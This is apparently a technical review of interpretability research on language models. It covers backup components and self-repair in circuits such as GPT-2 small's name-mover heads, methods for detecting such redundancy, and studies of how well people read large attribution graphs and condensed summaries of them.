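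## Whether summaries of the undisturbed model hide backups

Removing the members of a box one at a time can show whether they replace each other. A component outside the diagram that contributed little or nothing while the model ran normally can also act as a replacement. Attribution graphs and most edge rankings start from that normal run, so they may leave out such backups. Researchers disagree about how common these backups are and whether an explanation of a single answer needs to mention them.

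### A majority is enough

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use a majority vote to illustrate the problem. Suppose nine identical components each vote for one of two answers. On the original input they all vote for "Rome", and on the counterfactual input they all vote for "Paris". A researcher names five of them as the mechanism and feeds the counterfactual input to the other four. "Rome" still wins by five votes to four, so the five named components explain 100% of the behaviour. Any of the other 125 possible sets of five would too. A search that prefers small sets will return one of these sets and leave out four components that do the same job.

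In a more realistic version, the voters are ten rough heuristics that usually agree. Each adds 1 to a sum, and a sigmoid function, which levels off for large sums, turns the sum into a probability. With all ten, the sum is 10 and the probability is almost 100%. If three of them receive the counterfactual input and contribute −1 instead, the sum is 4 and the probability is still 98%, so the other seven look like a nearly complete explanation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that such scores, including their own proportion explained, measure whether a set of paths is sufficient but don't show whether it is complete.

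Testing whether the set is necessary doesn't always reveal the omitted voters. If the five named voters receive the counterfactual input and the other four keep the original, "Paris" wins, so the five pass as both sufficient and necessary even though the explanation omits four identical voters. Silencing the five would expose the omission, because the remaining four would still elect "Rome". Switching just one of the five to "Paris" would also expose it, because "Rome" would then win by eight votes to one in the full model but lose by four votes to five in the five-voter explanation.

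### Name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

The best-documented backups are in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for sentences like the one about Mary and John. The task is called indirect object identification because the right answer is the person who receives the drink. Three attention heads, called name movers, help write "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed them, other heads took over, and the published circuit includes eight of these as backup name movers.

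Gong and colleagues measured how well the backups compensate. In the intact model, the logit difference between the two names is 2.57. Removing all three name movers lowers it by only 0.28, or 11%, while the eight backups' direct contribution to it rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together has 1.9 times the effect of the heads' individual effects summed, a ratio that would be 1 if those effects were additive.

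The eight backup heads together contribute 0.57, about a fifth of the whole effect, although Gong and colleagues call them dormant. That is an average of roughly 0.07 per head. These heads contribute weakly until others fail, so a ranked list is likely to drop them for being small even if none of their contributions is zero.

### Self-repair in a larger model

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. This compensation is called the Hydra effect or self-repair. The team compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. The direct effect is the amount the layer itself adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer's output is replaced with its output on other prompts.

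For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because damage to one layer can spread to later ones. If a layer adds 2.0 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6, later layers must have made up the other 1.4, or 70%. McGrath and colleagues measured roughly that share in the middle of the network.

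This compensation had two sources. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before, as the backup name movers do. Late MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading answer also lowered it less. This second effect accounted for more of the compensation at greater depth, and for almost all of it at layer 23 of 32. The 70% figure therefore overstates the role of backups, because it includes the weaker suppression by these MLPs.

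Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 has backups because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. DeepMind trained the 7-billion-parameter model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training occasionally breaks components and so favours networks that still work when this happens, but they did not test this.

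### Measuring again after the removal

Gong and colleagues search for backups with a method they call conditional co-ablation. It starts with a set S of components that the researcher already regards as the main mechanism, and it measures the effect of removing every other component u twice:

score(u) = E(removing u after S is gone) − E(removing u from the intact model)

E measures how much the logits change. It is the variance of the changes across all possible tokens, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities and averaged over prompts. Suppose there are only two possible names, each with a probability of 50%. In the intact model, removing a head raises one logit by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.01. After S is removed, removing the same head changes the logits by 0.5 in each direction, which gives a variance of 0.25. The head's score is the difference,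 0.24. Even an important head scores zero if removing it has the same effect in both conditions.

Because E squares the changes, the score is biased towards heads that were already strong. A head whose changes grow from 1.0 to 1.1 scores 0.21, almost as much as the head in the example, although its effect grew by only a tenth. Gong and colleagues also tried dividing by the original effect, but kept the difference as their main score partly because the ratio is unreliable when the original effect is close to zero.

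The theoretical reason for measuring twice is that scores from the intact model can't always distinguish a silent backup from an irrelevant component, as shown by the proof mentioned with the invented example. That proof applies to perfectly silent backups, but the ones in GPT-2 small are not quite silent.

Testing pairs of components may not be enough either. Suppose two main heads can replace each other, and a third head takes over only when both are gone. Removing the third head along with either main head changes nothing, but removing all three destroys the behaviour. Gong and colleagues prove that when a set S of other components is removed, the change in a component's effect is the sum of its interactions with every subset of S, so one measurement with all of S removed includes three-way interactions as well as pairwise ones. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the three name movers,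 and scoring them all takes 284 evaluations on the test prompts, two for each head and two for reference.

On this circuit, the method ranked a documented backup above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score from the intact model. About eight of the 133 other heads still rank above a typical backup. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Removing the sixteen best matches instead of the name movers gave 40% on average, slightly worse than chance. Applying the before-and-after comparison to a gradient-based ranking gave 93.8%, so most of the improvement comes from measuring again after the removal and doesn't require exact ablations.

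Comparing 94.1% with 66.5% isn't entirely fair, because researchers originally identified the backups by how they changed after the name movers were removed. Gong and colleagues ran a better test that doesn't depend on the published list. They removed the name movers and held selected heads at their original outputs so they couldn't respond. Holding the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding the method's own top eight lowered it by 0.90, which suggests that the published list misses some of the heads responsible for the repair. Holding eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread.

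They also tested whether the extra heads make the circuit more complete. When the name movers are removed, a complete circuit should respond as the full model does, so comparing the two can reveal missing heads. Initially, the circuit's drop in logit difference was 0.47 away from the full model's. Adding the top eight heads reduced this incompleteness to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. However, adding heads chosen only for their large effect after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, even though holding those heads fixed caused a loss of just 0.03. A low incompleteness score therefore doesn't prove that the added heads do the repair.

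Results beyond this circuit are more modest. In eleven of twelve further tests in GPT-2 small, the scores agreed in direction with independently measured repair, but the rank correlation averaged only 0.12 across all twelve. In each of eight other models, the induction heads that the method selected completed a circuit better than random heads did, and in five of the eight they also did better than the model's next strongest induction heads.

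### Holding possible backups still

Conditional co-ablation requires a main mechanism to remove. Vaidyanathan and colleagues wanted to find components without knowing in advance which were primary and which were backups. Their approach uses the witnesses described earlier, later components that stay at their original values during an intervention. For a patched set M and a set of witnesses W, the loss is

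loss(M; W) = Y(original run) − Y(M at counterfactual values, W at original values)

where Y is the logit difference and everything outside M and W is free to respond. Researchers rarely know which witnesses to choose, so the method averages over many random choices of M and W. They call the result a witness-integrated effect. If a random draw puts a primary component and its backup in the same patched set, the joint effect shows up. If the backup is a witness, the primary's own contribution does.

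| Group of heads in GPT-2 small | Loss with no witnesses | Loss averaged over witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Primary name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Without witnesses, the backups look about five times as important as the heads they back up, because the backups compensate when the primaries are patched, but nothing compensates as well when the backups are patched. Ordinary ablation can therefore hide the primaries more than it hides the backups, at least when researchers test the backups as a group. A ranking by direct contribution has the opposite weakness, since it credits the primaries properly but splits the backups into eight small entries.

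The measured effect is the patched set's direct effect if every later component is a witness, and the total effect if none is. McGrath and colleagues compared these two measures, and witness-integrated effects lie between them.

Using witnesses in the search did not reliably produce better circuits, although the reversed ranking makes intuitive sense. Holding all available witnesses fixed made the circuits worse on every score in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made them more specific to the task but less faithful, and removing them did less damage. One likely reason is that patching large sets already exposes many of the same interactions. Another is that the final scoring, unlike the search, lets every backup respond.

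### Comparing faithfulness with kill

The kill score of Vaidyanathan and colleagues measures how much of the effect is lost when a circuit is removed. When effects add up, kill equals faithfulness. If a circuit produces 70% of the effect on its own, for example, removing it also eliminates 70%. If faithfulness is higher than kill, something outside the circuit can replace part of its effect, as the backup did in the invented example. If kill is higher, part of the circuit's effect depends on components outside it.

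The comparison requires both scores to use the same circuit, ablation and baseline, and it can fail even then. In the vote among nine components, patching with counterfactual votes makes both scores 0% for any four voters and 100% for any five, so the gap between them is zero at every size. Duplicates outside a circuit can also offset missing partners.

Published results show why faithfulness alone is not enough. Across fifteen combinations of model and task, average faithfulness, weighted toward small circuits, was 0.58 for Arora and colleagues' method and 0.59 for the default version of Vaidyanathan and colleagues' program. Their average kill scores were 0.55 and 0.65. The difference in kill fits how the two methods learn. Arora and colleagues' method patches everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues' program patches the circuit itself.

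A high kill score can also result from removing something that every task needs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill on this task) − mean of max(0, kill on each other task)

Suppose a circuit has a kill of 0.8 on its own task and of 0.1, 0.3, 0 and −0.2 on four others. The average damage to the others is 0.1, because the −0.2 is an improvement and counts as zero, so the net score is 0.7. In Qwen3-1.7B, circuits from integrated gradients matched the best methods on kill in four of five tasks, but their net scores were negative in three. Their strongest heads tended to be the same across tasks. These circuits had damaged machinery that many tasks share, but a reader who saw only the kill scores might think they had captured all the backups for each task.

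### Finding duplicates by searching in both directions

Kill can show that redundancy exists, but not where it is. Chen and colleagues locate duplicates by running each circuit search twice. The first search puts counterfactual values into the original run to find edges whose loss matters. The second puts original values into the counterfactual run to find edges that restore the behaviour. Edges found only by the first search belong to AND gates, since losing any one input breaks the gate but restoring only one doesn't repair it. Edges found only by the second belong to OR gates, since restoring any one input repairs the gate but losing only one doesn't break it. Edges found by both are ADDER edges.

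Most methods use only the first search, and they miss OR gates in different ways. Plain gradient rankings find none of the edges, because no single edge matters while the others are intact. ACDC, which removes edges one after another, finds one. It discards the first duplicate it tests because removing it doesn't change the behaviour, and keeps the last because the behaviour now depends on it. Methods that learn which edges to keep also tend to find one. Which duplicate survives depends on the order of the search or on its random starting values.

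As a result, repeated searches can return different circuits. With 1,000 edges for the Mary and John sentences, adding the second search reduced the average number of differing edges between two circuits by about 22 for ACDC and 90 for a method that learns a mask, but by only 5 for a gradient ranking. If repeated searches give different circuits with equally good scores, the model may contain interchangeable parts. Getting the same circuit each time is weak evidence against redundancy, because a method that can't detect duplicates will miss them on every run.

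The circuits from both searches were about as faithful as the usual ones of the same size, but removing them did more damage than removing the usual ones. Researchers who report only faithfulness would therefore have no reason to prefer them. The classification also relies on Chen and colleagues' assumption that the two searches should return equal numbers of edges. If one returns too many, ordinary ADDER edges end up in the wrong category. Neither search finds a fully silent backup, like the one in the invented example.

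### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like a backup switching on is usually a counterweight that was active all along. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements to be true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Instead of removing this signal, the researchers changed it by degrees, on a scale where λ = 1 is its normal value, λ = −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and λ = 0 lies halfway between. They then measured how much each later component r contributed to the right verdict:

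E(λ) = own + γλ

Here γ is the slope of r's response, and "own" is its contribution when λ is zero. A proportional response gives a straight line, whereas the contribution of a component that switched on only after the main signal failed would stay level and then rise. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the component contributes more as the main signal weakens. Lines fitted to three values of λ predicted the responses at two others with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. The size of the slope also correlated with how closely the weights connect a component to the main neurons. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach in the Mary and John task followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

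The backups that Ahmad and colleagues use as examples work against the right verdict in the undisturbed model, so a summary that kept their negative contributions could show them before anyone removed anything. On this account, much of the capacity for self-repair is visible in the undisturbed model, and summaries hide it mainly by dropping these suppressors or cancelling them out.

The evidence for proportional responses is good, but it doesn't rule out backups. A negative slope also fits a head that supports the answer in the normal run and supports it more when others fail, as the eight backups in GPT-2 small do together. The lines describe averages over many prompts, and components that switch on at different points on different prompts could produce a nearly straight average. Even the backup in the invented example would pass this test, because its contribution rises in a straight line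 from zero to make up any shortfall. The experiments only lowered the main signal. Raising it above its normal value would help distinguish counterweights from backups, because a counterweight should then oppose the answer more strongly, while an idle backup would stay at zero.

### A behaviour with no second circuit

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for a backup and found none. They used beginnings such as "The bridge was inspected by the", where the next noun should be a person, and "The bridge was flooded by the", where it should be a thing. They measured the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus the average for several hundred nouns for things. In GPT-2 small and three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, they used integrated gradients to find circuits with a faithfulness of at least 85%. The circuit for Qwen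 3 4B contained 1.7% of the edges, and the others contained 7% to 13%.

Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness to between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the model. None of the other sets of 20 edges tested reduced it below 0.58. In a new search without the top 20 edges, the best circuits reached only 0.02 to 0.06. In a search without any of the original circuit, the best reached less than 0.001.

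These results are strong evidence that nothing in the rest of the model can replace those 20 edges, but weaker evidence that the behaviour has no backup. One of the highest-scoring edges runs from the input to the first MLP, which seems to prepare information about the verb for later layers and adds little to the answer directly. A backup in later layers would probably need the same information. Removing that edge would then disable both the main mechanism and the backup, so the test could not show whether a backup exists. The name movers in GPT-2 small are near the output, so their backups still receive the information they need when the name movers are removed. A comparable test here would remove only the late MLPs that add most to the preference for people or things, then look for components that compensate.

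Punzo and colleagues warn that a backup could depend on a different objective, different data or a much larger set of edges. Their finding is still a reason not to assume that every behaviour has a second circuit.

### Whether an explanation needs the backups

Requiring every part of an explanation to be necessary would be too strict where mechanisms work in parallel. If two routes are duplicates, neither is necessary, so the requirement would reject both. The basketball diagram of Ameisen and colleagues is meant to show which routes the model used on one prompt. If its two routes are duplicates, the diagram is still right to include both. If a third route was inactive on that prompt, the diagram could omit it and still describe accurately how the model reached that answer, but it would be a poor guide to what happens after an intervention. McGrath and colleagues raise the same issue when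 they ask whether responsibility lies with the component that acts in the intact network or with those that would compensate for its loss.

Whether a short summary can leave out the backups depends on how someone will use it. To learn how GPT-2 small produced "Mary", it may be enough to know about the three name movers and the smaller contributions around them. But if someone removed those three to stop the model from producing "Mary", 89% of the logit difference would remain. Even in an account of the normal run, a summary can leave out only components that contribute little or nothing. The eight backups contribute 0.57 in that run, so the account should mention them as a group.

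Standard steering experiments on supernode diagrams are poorly suited to finding backups. They fix MLP outputs, which can keep a backup from responding, as in the invented example. They also freeze attention patterns, which keeps heads from compensating by attending to a different position. A diagram can therefore pass every one of these tests even if the model has a strong backup.

### What each form can reveal

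| Form | Redundancy it can show | What it leaves hidden | Measurement to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supernodes | Duplicates that are active on the prompt, and counterweights if they have their own box | Whether one box can replace another, and silent backups | Remove one box, then several together, with attention and later layers free to respond, and record which other features become more active |
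| Sets of paths | Alternative mechanisms, if researchers find several separate sets that each preserve the behaviour | Any mechanism outside the one set they report | Give the named paths the counterfactual input and the rest the original, then search the rest for another set |
| Ranked edges | Active duplicates if the score measures direct contributions, and counterweights if the list keeps signs | Duplicates that plain gradients miss, weak backups below the cutoff, and silent ones | Remove the highest-ranked components and rank the others again |
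| Share explained | None by itself, although a score above 100% can point to a missing suppressor | How much of the behaviour survives without the chosen part | Report kill beside faithfulness, and compare how the circuit and the full model respond to the same removal |

Some of these additions take little compute. Kill needs one more patched run for each prompt, and a gradient method can produce the second ranking without ablating every component separately. Rebuilding an attribution graph after an intervention takes more work, because the local replacement model matches only the run researchers built it for.

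All of these measurements depend on which components are removed. In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers exposed the backups, but removing other sets of heads, which did similar damage, did not. Researchers who find no backup should report which components they removed and which they left free to respond.

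## Whether shorter summaries help readers understand

Each of the four forms can hide redundancy, but people usually justify them by saying that readers understand more from a short account than from a full graph. Experiments on other kinds of diagram show that large graphs are too hard for most readers. But as of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled study of people reading attribution graphs, or an experiment that presents the same distributed effect in these four forms and compares what readers learn. The evidence comes from related fields and from researchers' accounts of their own work.

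### The time it takes to read a graph

In their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Checking that picture with experiments can take longer. These times apply when the method works, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts. If failed attempts took just as long, each success would take four to eight hours of reading on average.

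Later papers repeat the figure with small changes. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* gives one to two hours to annotate a graph fully, and Birardi and Paulo give about two hours per prompt for an experienced reader. Both cite Lindsey and colleagues, so the figures all come from one informal estimate by the people who developed the method. A newcomer would presumably need longer, since Lindsey and colleagues warn that their display takes some time to master.

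Whether a graph gave "satisfying insight" is also the researchers' own judgement. They believe the graphs showed them mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they note that they did not register hypotheses beforehand or make a blinded comparison.

### Finding a path through a large diagram

The evidence is better on how size affects people's reading of ordinary node-link diagrams, which draw nodes as dots and edges as lines. In *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 22 people with a background in computer science to find the shortest path between two highlighted nodes and count the nodes on it. Each person saw 42 diagrams with 25 to 175 nodes and two, four or six edges per node. Participants could answer "unsure" but could not interact with the diagrams.

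| Edges per node | Size from which people were wrong or unsure more than half the time |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 nodes |
| 4 | 75 nodes |
| 6 | 50 nodes |

In diagrams with six edges per node and at least 75 nodes, people were right about one time in six, no better than guessing. Ratings of difficulty rose steadily with the number of nodes, but in the densest diagrams response times did not, probably because people soon saw that the task was too hard and chose "unsure".

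The researchers also recorded pupil size and brain activity. Most of these measures rose with difficulty and then fell on the hardest diagrams, even when they left out the "unsure" answers. Yoghourdjian and colleagues think participants had stopped trying. A short reading time can therefore mean either that the diagram is easy or that the reader has given up.

A pruned attribution graph with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges has dozens of edges per node, far more than any diagram in this experiment. Even the 55-node graph for "IASG" is in the range where people struggled with dense diagrams. But reading an attribution graph is a different task, because the reader can start from the strongest edges and ignore most of the others, and doesn't usually need to find the shortest path. The limits in the table are good evidence that few people could trace connections in a printed attribution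 graph, but they don't set a maximum size for circuit diagrams.

Other experiments add little evidence. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of studies in which people read node-link diagrams, found that researchers rarely test directly how large a readable diagram can be. *Bridging Network Science And Vision Science* (Bae, Cave and colleagues, 2025) adds that past results are hard to generalise because the experiments measured performance without identifying the perceptual processes that caused it.

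### Merging nodes

Supernodes reduce the number of lines as well as the number of nodes. *Edge Compression Techniques for Visualization of Dense Directed Graphs* (Dwyer, Henry Riche and colleagues, 2013) reports the two experiments closest to this case, both on people who knew little or no graph theory. If ten nodes all have an edge to the same target, a diagram can put the ten in a box and draw one arrow from the box. Readers who have learned the rule can still recover every original edge.

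The first experiment compared plain diagrams with two kinds of grouping on graphs of 7 to 15 nodes. In simple grouping, all nodes in a box have the same neighbours. Nested grouping only requires them to have the same neighbours outside the box, so a box can contain its own edges and smaller boxes. Nested grouping reduced one graph from 66 edges to 12. Participants looked for shortest paths, and the analysis included 14 of the 15 participants.

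People were about 85% to 90% accurate with all three kinds of diagram, and the differences were not statistically significant. When they answered correctly, they were 23% faster with simple grouping than with plain diagrams, and 36% faster with nested grouping. But they rated nested grouping harder to learn and were less confident in their answers with it. Overall, they preferred simple grouping.

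The second experiment tested heavier compression on 14 new people by letting arrows cross the edges of boxes, so that fewer arrows were needed. With few or a moderate number of crossings, accuracy was 84% to 85%. With the most crossings, and so the fewest arrows, accuracy fell to 66%, and people were slower than with a moderate number.

One participant kept assuming that nodes in the same box were connected to each other, even after training. A reader of a supernode diagram could easily make a similar mistake and assume that features in the same box work together, when the box may only show that a researcher gave them similar labels.

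The gains in speed come from an unusually favourable kind of grouping, in which an arrow from a box applies to every member of that box. An arrow between supernodes instead combines many different weights, so readers can't recover the individual edges from it.

Archambault, Purchase and Pinaud (2010), in *The Readability of Path-Preserving Clusterings of Graphs*, studied merged nodes that hide their members, which are more like supernodes in a printed figure. Overall, they found no significant difference between merged and unmerged graphs. Merging could help when the graph was highly connected. When a large graph could be reduced to a few merged nodes, merging also helped readers answer questions about the whole graph, but it could make them worse at answering questions about local attributes. If this carries over to supernodes, readers of the "DAG" graph should find it easier to see that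 there are three main routes and harder to tell which "Analytics" feature matters.

### Bundling edges

Edge bundling leaves a graph's nodes unchanged and merges lines that run in similar directions into one thick cable, much as a diagram might use one arrow for a large set of paths. Wallinger, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Perceive Bundling?*, asked people with technical expertise to describe bundled and straight-line drawings of social networks. Participants generally preferred the bundled drawings. But tight bundles can make two nodes look connected when they aren't, and participants tended to follow these false connections even while remarking that the drawings were ambiguous. The route of a bundle also changed which nodes they saw as a cluster.

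This study was qualitative, so it doesn't give an error rate. It shows that readers can prefer a diagram, and even notice that it is ambiguous, and still be misled by it.

Wallinger and Kobourov (*A Task Taxonomy for Edge and Trail Bundling*, 2026) collected 102 papers on bundling and found 444 mentions of tasks in 49 of them. Of these mentions, 80 were about finding or locating bundles, and none were about comparing two individual edges. They conclude that bundling helps people reason about groups but makes single connections harder to read. Only eight papers examined whether a bundle that a viewer sees is real or an artefact of the drawing. The same question applies to supernodes, and circuit researchers usually answer it by intervening on the model, without testing whether readers can tell real groups from artefacts.

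### New concepts in a short explanation

Counting nodes and arrows doesn't measure the difficulty that new concepts add. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of logical rules of varying complexity. Some explanations defined new concepts, which the researchers call cognitive chunks, and used them in later rules. Adding new concepts slowed people down more than repeating the same terms did, but the effects on accuracy were less clear.

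Grouping six features into a supernode called "say D" removes five nodes from the diagram, but the reader has to learn what "say D" means and remember it while following the arrows. The same is true of names such as "name mover" in a circuit found by path patching. Even a single percentage depends on terms the reader has to know, such as the ablation and the baseline. The experiment by Lage and colleagues used rules, so it doesn't show how many supernodes are too many, but it is a reason to count unfamiliar labels as part of a summary's length.

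### Reading quickly, predicting correctly and feeling sure

Saying that a summary is easier to understand can mean that people read it faster, predict more accurately what the model will do after an intervention, or feel more confident that they understand. In the experiment by Dwyer and colleagues, nested grouping made people faster but less confident, and did not significantly change their accuracy. Bundled drawings were popular even though people followed connections in them that didn't exist.

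Understanding a diagram is different from understanding the model. In an experiment on shortest paths, the diagram contains the right answer, but a circuit diagram omits part of the mechanism, so even a careful reader can draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The invented model from earlier makes this easy to check. Suppose readers take each summary at face value, treat it as complete and assume that members of a box contribute equally. They would make these predictions about removing parts of the model:

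| Summary | Remove all twenty weak paths | Remove the strong path P | Remove the suppressor S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two strongest edges | No change | Falls by 1.0 | Rises by 0.5 |
| Supernodes, with S separate | Falls by 2.0 | Falls by 1.0 | Rises by 0.5 |
| Supernodes, with S among the weak paths | Falls by about 1.4 | Falls by 1.0 | Falls by about 0.07 |
| Named set of paths with a score of 100% | Changes by an unknown amount | Changes by an unknown amount | Changes by an unknown amount |
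| Share explained alone | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
| What the model does | Falls by 2.0 | No change | Rises by 0.5 |

The two-edge diagram would probably be the fastest to read, but it gives only one correct prediction, while the diagram with S in its own box gives two. Every summary that predicts a definite change for P is wrong, because the backup takes over. A reader could understand any of these diagrams perfectly, feel sure of the answer and still be wrong about the model.

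Circuit researchers test their predictions with interventions, and Ameisen and colleagues found that the results generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations. But the people making those predictions had studied the full graph, including its features and text examples. Their success is evidence that the graph is accurate, but it doesn't show that someone who has seen only the published diagram would predict the same results.

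Birardi and Paulo describe two ways of grouping features for the same kind of prompt, which would be useful to compare. For the question about Dallas, a person put 21 features into five groups, which gave a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The automatic method put 458 features into eight groups and scored 0.83 and 0.53. The automatic grouping accounts for more of the graph but has far more features to inspect. Their experiments compare how well the two sets of groups change the model's answer, so they don't test which set helps a person understand it.

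### Opening a supernode again

Supporters of short diagrams can reply that the printed figure is only a starting point. In the display that Ameisen and colleagues built, readers can hover over a node to see what it responds to, click on it for more information, follow paths, return to earlier ones and group nodes into their own supernodes. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graph "not particularly useful on its own" and consider the display one of their main contributions.

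This is a good answer for researchers willing to spend an hour or two on a prompt, but it is less convincing for ordinary readers. Lindsey and colleagues describe all their main results in simplified form so that readers can follow the paper without using the display. Neither paper reports how many readers open the interactive graphs, which supernodes they inspect, or whether doing so changes their conclusions, so we don't know whether readers recover the details that the short diagram leaves out.

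Opening a box also brings back some of the difficulty that grouping was meant to remove. In the human grouping for Dallas, a box contains about four features on average, which a reader could inspect one by one. In the automatic grouping, the average is about 57, enough to make paths hard to trace in an ordinary node-link diagram when many edges connect the features.

Expanding a summary can't restore everything. A display can show the members of a supernode, and pruned edges if the software has kept them. But a silent backup was never in the graph, so the display can show it only by including results from interventions.

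### Language models as readers

The size of a diagram matters less if the reader is a language model, because it can work from text instead of following crossing lines. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* reports that grouping a graph of 40 to 80 features with GPT-5 mini costs about 5 cents. A graph of about 585 features costs about 60 cents and uses 728,000 input tokens. The cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, without the sudden limit that people reached in the experiment on shortest paths.

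This makes it practical to look at many more graphs. The researchers annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, which would cost about $50 at 5 cents each. People would need 1,000 to 2,000 hours, at one to two hours per graph. GPT-5.4, a larger OpenAI model, then rated how interesting the annotated graphs were, and the researchers reviewed ten of them by hand.

They found two of the ten graphs interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers and streams were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning to name a river. In the other, the name of an Academy Award was due next, and separate groups of features promoted several categories at once. Finding two in ten makes the filter useful for generating ideas, but it doesn't show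 how many interesting graphs the filter missed among the other 990.

Reading more text is also different from understanding a mechanism. As described earlier, GPT-5 mini didn't receive the edges between features, and its labels for addition were coarse even though other language models gave its groups high detection scores. Those scores don't measure human understanding. *ADAG* likewise has a language model interpret a circuit and help check the interpretation. Stronger models that also receive the edges and the results of interventions might do much better, and their predictions would be easy to compare with what the model under study does.

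If a language model could reliably predict the effects of interventions from the full graph, it would not need supernodes or a short list of edges. People would still need a summary short enough to follow and check before acting on the model's conclusions, even if the model wrote that summary. Lindsey and colleagues argue that interpretability methods are useful only if people can understand and trust them.
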